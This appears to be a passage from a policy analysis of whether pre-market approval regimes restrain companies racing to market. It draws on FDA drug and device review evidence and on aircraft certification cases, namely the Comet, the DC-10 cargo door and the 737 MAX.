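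The 96% figure shows that an industry can be subject to pre-market approval on paper while nearly all its products avoid the demanding version. The law allows companies to use the easier route, so the figure isn't evidence of evasion. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 77% of the devices on an earlier version of the list were for radiology, where a doctor often looks at the same image. A clinical trial for every such product might not be worth the cost.

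Equivalence can also weaken the advantage of being first. Once a company has taken a new kind of device through De Novo, its rivals can cite that device as a predicate. This gives firms less reason to hurry, but also less reason to pay for the original tests.

### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced a new kind of voucher for drugs that serve national priorities, including unmet medical needs, domestic manufacturing and lower prices. Companies can't sell these vouchers. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that the aim was to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. The FDA said its approval standards would stay the same.

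The race for an obesity pill shows how competition can continue during review. Novo Nordisk already had an approved GLP-1 pill, and Eli Lilly wanted approval for a competing one, later named Foundayo. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) draws on anonymous interviews with current and former FDA staff. When the White House announced that both companies would cut their prices on obesity drugs, staff had to rush to vet vouchers for the companies before President Trump's news conference. Lilly then asked the FDA to shorten its 60-day completeness check to one week, and they settled on two. One person involved said that important chemistry data appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

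The FDA approved Foundayo on 1 April 2026. The voucher shortened the time for more evidence to arrive before the decision, though it did not shorten the main trials, two of which treated patients for 72 weeks. In its approval letter, the FDA required Lilly to complete another trial, ACHIEVE-4, and report on heart and liver safety by July 2026. The ordinary deadline for a decision was 20 January 2027, so reviewers working to that deadline could have read the results before deciding. The results were reassuring. In September, chemXplore's *FDA approves Lilly's Foundayo (orforglipron), oral GLP‑1 for anytime dosing* listed a report that patients on Foundayo had fewer major cardiovascular events than patients on insulin. Patients probably gained from the earlier approval, but the evidence came after the decision, as it had with Sputnik V.

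How fast the reviews were depends on when counting starts. In *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025), HHS, the health department that oversees the FDA, promised a decision within one to two months of "filing", which comes after the completeness check. Eglovitch (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, relays a complaint that Makary was comparing these shorter times, counted from filing, with review times counted from submission.

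| Drug | Use | Days the FDA publicized | Days from submission to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tec-Dara | Blood cancer | 55 | 90 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 44 | 104 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | 50 | 71 |

A higher dose of Novo Nordisk's Wegovy injection met the target even when counted from submission, taking 54 days. An earlier FDA program for cancer drugs was also fast, with a median review time of 3.3 months from submission, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed*. By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 of the new priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual.

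Critics doubted that reviewers could do careful work in so little time. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, told Perrone that a one- to two-month review had no scientific precedent. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) cites a study from before the new vouchers in which drugs from expedited programs had a 48% higher rate of safety-related label changes. Those programs often cover serious illnesses and may accept less evidence, so the difference isn't necessarily due to quick reviews.

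FDA scientists sometimes slowed the process. In January 2026, Reuters reported that they had delayed a decision on wider use of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month because of reported harms, including a death. Political influence didn't always help the company either. Public Citizen describes a memo about a former head of the FDA's drug center who repeatedly overruled career staff on Tzield, reportedly to block its approval. Capture theory predicts interference on a company's behalf, so this case looks more like ordinary political control than capture.

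Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the program, but the health department denied this. McGovern notes that the agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and that career scientists had resumed control of the timelines for the nine drugs still in the program.

### Evidence against this position

Companies racing for approval can still be competing to produce good evidence. The skeptics' case would be much weaker if approval requirements had led companies to run extra tests or abandon products they would otherwise have sold.

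Disc Medicine's drug bitopertin, for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful, is a partial example. The company had one of the first vouchers, yet the FDA refused approval after four months. Tablets & Capsules' *FDA Issues CRL for Disc Rare Disease Drug, Despite National Priority Voucher* reports that the drug lowered a harmful substance in the blood, but the FDA was not convinced that this predicted a benefit to patients. The company is now relying on a further trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*. The refusal stopped the company from selling the drug before that trial's results arrived, but it didn't cause the trial, which was already under way.

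It is harder to show that the approval requirement caused a company to abandon a product. Pfizer dropped danuglipron, its candidate in the race for an obesity pill, during clinical trials. epocrates links the decision to signs of liver damage. Only Pfizer's internal records could show how much the prospect of an FDA refusal influenced the decision. Without a legal requirement for trials before sale, though, Pfizer might have discovered the liver problem only after patients had started buying the pill.

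## The case that approval costs more than it saves

Critics of approval accept that it slows companies down, but they object that it delays good products along with bad ones, and that nobody counts the people whom an earlier launch would have helped. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion article, uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for patients who die while a regulator holds back an effective treatment. Its main example is the beta blocker propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Europe, and approved it for high blood pressure only about a decade later. The article cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. American doctors could prescribe propranolol for unapproved uses once it was on sale, so the second delay probably did less harm than its length suggests.

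Critics of pre-market approval also argue that regulators are too cautious because officials get the blame when an approved drug kills people but rarely when a good drug arrives late. Henry and Ottaviani's model can show the effect. Suppose that for patients, as in the earlier example, a bad approval is a loss of 3 and a good one is a gain of 1, but officials fear a scandal so much that they treat a bad approval as a loss of 9. They then require a 90% chance that a drug is good before approving it, instead of 75%. A drug with an 80% chance of being good stays off the market, although approving it would help patients on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2).

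Officials do sometimes get blamed for delay. In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments, and four years later Congress passed the user-fee law to speed up reviews. But those patients knew that they were dying and that drugs existed, while most people who would have done better on a new blood-pressure pill never learn that they missed a better treatment.

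### New drugs after the 1962 law

In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the 1962 amendments, which made companies prove that their drugs worked. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before. An average of 42 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when demand for medicine grows. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) explains that he fitted this relationship to the years 1948 to 1962, using measures such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected it forward and attributed the whole shortfall between the projected and actual numbers of drugs to the amendments.

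The shortfall in new drugs did not seem to consist mainly of ineffective ones. Peltzman used ratings from hospitals, panels advising state welfare agencies, and the American Medical Association's drug council, which judged fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective, both before and after 1962. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, reports that Peltzman also concluded that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug, cost consumers $50 million a year by weakening price competition, and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented.

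This method is weak because it attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, pointed out that new drugs were also becoming rarer in England, France and Germany, and argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that this caution alone would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs, even if the FDA's staff had "gone fishing for the next couple of years". Safety tests had also become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have run some of them even without a legal requirement.

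Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate the law's effect from these other causes. British companies had access to the same science and had lived through thalidomide, but Britain didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1971. For each country, the researchers counted the new chemical entities both discovered and introduced there per million dollars of research spending.

| | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
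|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 5.9-fold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | 2.8-fold |

If American research would otherwise have declined at the British rate, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about two (5.9 ÷ 2.8 = 2.1). The paper's statistical models similarly estimated that the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 over its first decade, more than a third of the total increase. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law had a large effect but wrong to treat it as the only cause.

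The British figures before 1962 cover only two years, which is a weak baseline. But the method probably understates the law's effect, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies also wanted to sell in America. The results are good evidence that the law made new drugs much more expensive. They don't show whether the extra evidence was worth the money, since patients and doctors benefit from knowing which drugs work.

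### The drug lag with Britain

Another way to measure what patients lose to approval is to count the drugs available in one country but not in another. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Critics of the FDA called the American delay the "drug lag".

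The gap was especially wide for heart disease. According to a 1979 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the FDA approved no new blood-pressure drugs between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. The FDA had certainly become slower. Its average review time for a new chemical entity rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, by Grabowski and colleagues' admittedly crude figures.

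The FDA cleared nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, five years after Britain did. According to the economics website Econlib, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe drugs because of the delay. That number depends on how many patients would have switched to nitrazepam. Under Britain's more permissive policy, however, patients suffered more toxic reactions to new drugs than Americans did.

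*The drug lag*, a later update, found that Britain was still an average of 1.9 years ahead of the United States between 1978 and 1987. Its lead ranged from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs. But the gap in the number of drugs available in only one country had narrowed. From 1977 to 1987, 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

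### How the lag reversed

By the 2000s the FDA was faster than its main counterparts. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues at Yale examined 510 applications approved between 2001 and 2010 by the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or Health Canada. The first row of the table below shows the median review times, as given by Pharmacy Times, for the 72 drugs that all three agencies approved. RAPS reported that 64% of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe won American approval first, as did 86% of those approved in both the United States and Canada. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reviews New Drug Applications Faster than European, Canadian Regulators* (2012), Ross says the results contradict complaints about slow American reviews.

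Newer comparisons support the same conclusion. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* covers cancer drugs, *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* tracks 241 drugs across five regulators, and *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* includes Switzerland.

| Drugs compared | FDA median | EMA median | Other regulators |
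|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by all three agencies, 2001–2010 | 268 days | 356 days | Canada, 366 days |
| Cancer drugs, 2010–2019 | 200 days | 426 days | |
| First approved by the FDA or EMA in 2014–2018 | 9.6 months | 14.1 months | Japan, 9.2 months |
| New active substances, 2019–2021 | 244 days | 428 days | Switzerland, 447 days |

Little of the recent gap comes from American officials working faster. In the Swiss comparison, the agencies' own scientific assessment took 184 days at the FDA, 194 in Switzerland and 218 at the EMA. Much of the difference comes from the time companies take to answer questions and from the legal steps after the assessment.

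How soon a drug reaches patients also depends on when the company applies. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* found that median review times differed by about five months across the five regulators, while the median delay before applying ranged from zero at the FDA to 18.5 months in Australia. America's lead was also smaller for drugs with moderate or high benefit. Wardell's counts of drugs on sale may have mixed slow reviews with late applications, since a drug could be missing from America because nobody had applied to sell it there.

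These comparisons undermine the old charge that the FDA is unusually slow. They don't address Peltzman's main concern, which was the drugs that companies never developed. Every regulator in the table can also veto a drug, so the figures don't measure how much sooner drugs would arrive without that power.

### What faster review was worth

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of quicker reviews under the user-fee law. They calculated a gain of $7–11 billion for companies and $7–20 billion for consumers, together equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. For that maximum, they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped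 nobody.

But the estimate of 56,000 life-years lost is too low to be a true maximum, because it relies on reports that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, and such reports miss most cases. The count based on those reports was 1,349 deaths from Vioxx. David Graham and colleagues used a large health plan's records to estimate that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks. If 44% were fatal, the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. At the 16.2 years per death that Philipson and colleagues assumed, the loss from Vioxx alone would be about 627,000 life-years, twice their highest estimate of the gain.

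Blaming the user-fee law for all of those deaths would be just as extreme, because a slower review might only have delayed Vioxx by some months. Whether faster review did more good than harm therefore depends largely on how much of the harm from Vioxx it caused. The estimate is also about the speed of approval, and a large gain from faster reviews would not mean that patients would benefit from having no review at all.

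### The penalty for being first

Approval can also affect which firms want to go first. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern studied high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers, which need the full premarket approval described earlier. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the second. An earlier version, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), uses approvals from 1977 to 2007 and estimates that a delay of this length could cost the pioneer about 8% of the revenue it expects over the product's life.

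The two-firm example shows how such a penalty could restrain a race. When the first to sell took all 100, both firms paid 20 to finish sooner. If the regulator takes longer over the first product and the second firm learns from the leader's application, the leader might end up with 65 and the follower with 35. A firm that hurries alone then earns 65 − 10 − 20 = 35, less than the 40 it earns if neither hurries. If its rival hurries, a firm earns 25 by following and only 20 by hurrying too, so neither firm has a reason to rush in either case.

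But if inventing the product costs the pioneer another 60, it makes 100 − 10 − 60 = 30 when it has the whole market, and loses 5 when it has only 65 (65 − 10 − 60 = −5). A firm that expects this loss will wait for another firm to go first, and the product may never appear.

In this example, hurrying is no longer worthwhile once the leader's share falls below 70. The 8% revenue loss Stern measured is far smaller than the drop needed to reach that point, so it probably wouldn't end a race by itself, though it could still deter a company from developing an invention that was barely worth pursuing. Patents make the problem worse in Europe, because their term keeps running while a device is under assessment. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes a model in which three years of extra protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13%.

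Stern's evidence also suggests that regulators could remove much of the first entrant's longer wait by telling companies what an application should contain. After the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, reviews of later entrants became about 40% shorter. For drugs, where the requirements are more standardized, earlier research had found that the first entrant waits about a week less than the second. Unfamiliar technology explained little of the longer wait for devices. New designs of implantable defibrillators, for instance, still faced it when the FDA gave them a new product category, although its reviewers already understood how defibrillators worked.

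### Whether approval protects large firms

A fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies, in which FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for the easier 510(k) route. The $75 million is 7.5% of revenue for a company that expects $1 billion in sales and half of revenue for one that expects $150 million.

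Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies after 1962, which is consistent with this argument. More expensive science could have had the same effect, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the 1962 law was responsible. In heart devices, Stern found that financially constrained firms made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers, by 25% to 52% depending on the definition.

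Rogers has better evidence of causation, because the FDA relaxed its requirements for some established devices but not others. When it moved a type of device from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications rose by 140–315% relative to similar devices, and new entrants rose by 600%. When it moved devices from the middle class to the lowest, where companies generally only register their facilities, new entrants rose by 72%. Prices of outpatient procedures using those devices fell by 32%. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms.

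Serious injuries did not rise significantly after the first kind of change, and they fell after the second. This is the most persuasive finding for the view that approval can cost more than it saves, but it applies to products that the FDA already understood well enough to reclassify. Rogers warns that relaxing review while people are still discovering how a product can fail may increase risk.

### The alternatives to approval

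Rogers attributes part of the safety improvement to liability, because companies lost the legal defense that FDA clearance had given them when the requirement ended. Full premarket approval can offer even stronger protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that it blocks many lawsuits under state law. Approval may therefore weaken liability as a reason for companies to be careful. Liability's main weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. A company worth $10 million has little more to lose from a $500 million disaster than from a $10 million one. Consistent with this, Rogers found that the safety gains came mainly from larger firms.

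Compulsory insurance could fill that gap, because the insurer pays when the company can't and has a reason to charge careless companies more. But insurers need to know the risk, and a new kind of product has no history of claims. Trout found that some insurers have also underpriced risk to win business.

Disclosure leaves the decision to buyers and their advisers. Britain had a similar system for drugs before 1963. Companies registered new drugs with the health ministry, and a committee gave doctors its opinion of them, but the main safety controls applied only after a drug was on sale. Thalidomide harmed British children under that system. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* favors voluntary testing and information-sharing, which have a further problem because a company can skip a test whose result it fears.

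Recall avoids delaying good products, but it happens only after a product has hurt someone and the cause has been noticed. It works best when a defect causes sudden, recognizable accidents and the maker can repair it. A drug that slightly raises the rate of a common illness can stay on sale for years before anyone makes the connection, and withdrawing it does not help the patients it has already harmed.

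## Did certification restrain aircraft makers?

Certification has made aircraft makers test more and launch later, and in recent years it has held up Boeing while Airbus sold competing aircraft. It did not stop McDonnell Douglas or Boeing from playing down dangers that people working on their aircraft had already identified. The Comet, often cited alongside those two companies' failures, is different because its maker tested more than the rules required, but the rules did not include the test needed to reveal its flaw.

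### The Comet

The British company de Havilland started designing the Comet in September 1946. It had built only military aircraft during the war, and it decided to go straight to a jet rather than produce another conventional airliner. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955), the airline BOAC and the Ministry of Supply agreed to buy Comets in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes several companies competing to be first with a jet airliner. The Avro Jetliner first flew two weeks after the Comet. The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, on 2 May 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707.

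To be economical, the Comet had to be light and cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. Its cabin pressure therefore exceeded the outside pressure by about 8.25 pounds per square inch, 50% more than usual. This normal difference is labeled P in the table.

| Test of the cabin | British rules at the time | What de Havilland did |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test | 1.33 P | 2 P |
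| Pressure the design had to withstand | 2 P | 2.5 P |
| Repeated pressurization | No specific test | About 30 times between P and 2 P, and 2,000 times at slightly over P |

Fatigue is the cracking of metal under repeated loads, even when no single load is heavy enough to break it. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, the body that examined British aircraft, both believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue at its working pressure. Opinion began to change in mid-1952, after the Comet had entered service. In June 1953 the board proposed a test of 15,000 pressurizations. De Havilland then took the front section of cabin from its earlier tests and pressurized it about 16,000 more times before it cracked at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life.

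The result was misleading because de Havilland had already overloaded that section. Investigators later estimated the stress at a window corner at 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight. At 2 P it would have been 86,000, well above the metal's breaking strength of about 65,000. The metal at the corners had stretched permanently instead of breaking, which reduced the stress there whenever de Havilland pressurized the section again. The test section could therefore survive many more flights than the Comets in airline service, none of which had been through the same overload.

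On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC suspended its Comet flights, and a committee drawn from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and did not suspect the cabin structure, partly because of the fatigue test. De Havilland made dozens of changes, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March, although the cause was still unknown. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

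Government researchers at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, and after another 1,830 simulated ones its cabin burst, starting at a window corner. The Comet that crashed near Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one that crashed near Naples had made 900. These differences didn't concern the investigators, because fatigue life can vary ninefold or more between structures built to the same drawings.

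In 1956 Britain began requiring a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) credit the Comet with making the industry generally aware that an airframe has a limited fatigue life.

### Ignorance or haste?

The evidence suggests that Britain first certified the Comet mostly out of ignorance of its dangers. More than five years passed between the start of design and the full certificate, and BOAC spent a year on proving flights before carrying passengers. The court of inquiry found that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice, and nobody at the inquiry accused any party of knowingly taking unnecessary risks.

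De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier overloading might have lengthened the test section's life, but he thought 16,000 pressurizations left an ample margin. The court considered this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. Testing a new section would have given a more accurate result, but the inquiry found no sign that de Havilland reused the old one to save time.

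The return to service is better evidence of haste. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, told him that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba crash, but still recommended that flights resume. The Air Registration Board also saw no reason to wait, since the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The two opinions weren't independent, because Lord Brabazon chaired the Air Registration Board and sat on the Air Safety Board. Aircraft makers and airlines also held eight of the Air Registration Board's eighteen seats.

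A longer pause in flights might have saved the 21 people who died near Naples. The navy was still raising wreckage from the sea off Elba, and by August it had recovered about 70% of the aircraft, far more than expected in March. The tank test produced a result little more than two months after the decision to run it. But the researchers suspected the cabin largely because the two crashes were similar, so they might not have run the same test during a longer pause.

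De Havilland didn't keep its lead. The Comet returned to airline service only in 1958, in a redesigned version, and by then Boeing had a larger jet ready, the 707. According to the FAA account, the 707 had a "fail-safe" structure, in which other parts can carry the load if one part cracks. De Havilland lost more than it gained by being first, which is one reason to doubt that a race always rewards the first firm to market.

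### The DC-10's cargo door

McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were in a much closer race. In the late 1960s both companies were developing three-engined, wide-bodied airliners of almost the same size for the same customers, and the market was too small for both to do well. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 entered service in August 1971, about eight months before Lockheed's L-1011, which was delayed when its engine supplier went bankrupt.

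The DC-10's cargo doors opened outward, which left more room for freight. Cabin pressure pushes an inward-opening door tighter into its frame, but an outward-opening door depends entirely on its latches. If a door came off in flight, the cargo hold would lose pressure at once, and the air in the cabin above could push the floor down onto the cables that controlled the tail.

McDonnell Douglas had several warnings. *Destination Disaster* (1976), by the journalists Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page, describes a 1969 analysis by Convair, the subcontractor that built the doors. Convair identified ways a door failure could endanger the aircraft, but the analysis McDonnell Douglas gave the FAA left this danger out. In May 1970 a cargo door blew open during a pressure test on the ground, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The company modified the door, and the FAA certified the aircraft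 the following year.

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed and damaged the controls, but the crew landed safely in Detroit. The FAA's regional office began drafting an airworthiness directive, a public order that airlines must obey. Before the office could issue it, the head of the FAA, John Shaffer, made what became known as the "gentlemen's agreement" by telephone with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. They agreed that the company would ask airlines to make the repairs through service bulletins, which were not compulsory.

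Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, warned in a memo that more doors would inevitably come open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers didn't pass the warning on, partly because they feared having to pay for the redesign. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, recommended a better lock and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor, but the FAA required neither.

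On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off shortly after takeoff from Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people aboard died. McDonnell Douglas's records for that aircraft carried inspectors' stamps certifying door modifications that nobody had made. The FAA then ordered a redesign of the doors and later required stronger or better-vented floors on wide-bodied aircraft.

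Unlike the Comet, the DC-10 had a fault that its builders understood, so the case is direct evidence that certification can fail to prevent shortcuts. It is less certain how much the race contributed. An outward-opening door saves space whether or not a rival exists, and Convair's silence had more to do with who would pay than with the race. The race better explains the gentlemen's agreement. A public order would have drawn attention to a dangerous fault while airlines were choosing between the DC-10 and the L-1011, so McDonnell Douglas protected its sales by avoiding one.

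### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737. The following summer American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, prepared to place a very large order with Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, and American split its order between the two companies.

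Certification made it more attractive for Boeing to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. A new version of an existing aircraft can be approved sooner than a new type, and its unchanged parts can often stay under older safety rules. The first 737 was certified in 1967. As with medical devices that reach the market by resembling an earlier product, the easier route to approval encouraged the company to change as little as possible.

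Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present any new system as a minor change.

The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, activated only when two kinds of sensor reading both indicated an extreme maneuver, and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The new version relied on one sensor, which measured the angle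 between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this expansion when they agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. The committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

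The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air MAX, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if MCAS misfired. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

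In its final report, published in September 2020, the committee blamed the crashes on production pressure, bad technical assumptions, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. Its evidence of haste included a countdown clock that managers on the MAX program had put up and Boeing's decision to reject a backup way of calculating airspeed, partly because it might require more pilot training. The committee was run by Democrats and had the benefit of hindsight, but much of its case rests on Boeing's own documents.

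The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had spread information about MCAS across several documents and had not presented it to the FAA as one complete function. The panel thought fully informed FAA engineers would probably have asked for a closer examination. Boeing could describe a powerful new system as a small addition to an old one, even though it could not have skipped the flight tests without being caught.

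In all three cases the regulator was weakest after an accident had exposed a problem. British officials returned the Comet to service, the FAA accepted voluntary repairs to the DC-10, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying while waiting for new software. Each time, another crash followed. A regulator with doubts can wait before approving an aircraft, but once hundreds are in service, grounding them disrupts airlines and passengers, and officials have to justify that disruption while the evidence is still incomplete.

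### Who does the examining

Delegated certification is much older than the MAX. When the Comet flew, Britain's Air Registration Board left most inspection to the manufacturers' own inspectors and supervised the system. At the inquiry, critics suggested that inspectors should answer to the board, or that the board should run a second set of inspections. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report rejected both ideas on the grounds that duplication would add expense and that makers had to feel responsible for their own work. A maker's own inspection later failed badly on the Turkish DC-10, which carried false inspection stamps.

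By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that acted for the FAA, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. The House committee found cases in which such employees knew about a problem and did not tell the FAA.

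Defenders of delegation usually argue that the maker's engineers know the aircraft best and that the government could never hire enough people to replace them. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Flying also became much safer during decades when delegation was in use. The case for delegation is strong for routine checks but much weaker for a new system that can take control of the aircraft, because the maker's commercial interest is most likely to conflict with public safety there.

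Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and about later changes to that system. The FAA approves each maker's employee who acts on its behalf, and it can't delegate findings on new safety-critical features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about them. Under this law, Boeing would have had to disclose the expansion of MCAS.

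### Boeing's delays after the reform

Boeing's next three airliners have all been years late.

| Aircraft | First flight | Boeing's original date for deliveries | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | 2019 | Certified in August 2026 |
| 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | 2020 | Certified in October 2026 |
| 777-9, the first 777X | January 2020 | 2020 | Not yet certified |

*Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification* (Werner, 2026) reports that the MAX 7 took about a decade of effort. Part of the delay came from a fault in the system that keeps ice off the engines. If the system ran too long in dry air, it could overheat and break the engine's housing. Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 before it had a permanent fix. Then, in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, senators objected to the request, and Boeing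 withdrew it.

The MAX versions already in service had the same fault, and the FAA let them keep flying with instructions to pilots to limit their use of the system. The fault kept an unapproved aircraft out of service for years while approved ones carried passengers, which is one of aviation's clearest examples of how much more power a regulator has before approval. It also suggests that political attention, rather than certification alone, kept Boeing from getting its exemption.

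*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights totaling more than 2,000 hours and did another 1,000 hours of testing on the ground. The MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, including more demanding assessments of safety and of how pilots respond to failures. It has an improved system for measuring the angle of attack, since false readings of that angle had triggered MCAS. Newly built 737s must have similar protection from October 2027, and Boeing's customers must add it to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

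Boeing won one concession from Congress. The 2020 law barred the FAA, after December 2022, from certifying airliners that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing warned that it might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the cockpit, and Congress lifted the deadline in return for the safety improvements that airlines must now install. Boeing still waited almost four more years for the certificate, although skeptics of approval can fairly say that the company got a rule changed when it could not comply.

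That wait is good evidence of restraint, because Boeing had a lot to gain from delivering the MAX 10 sooner. Airbus had been delivering the competing A321neo since 2017, while Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 and could not deliver any. Werner (2026), in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, expects the first to go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027. But the wait probably hurt Boeing less than it seems, because Airbus was sold out for years ahead and a dissatisfied customer could not easily get an A321neo instead.

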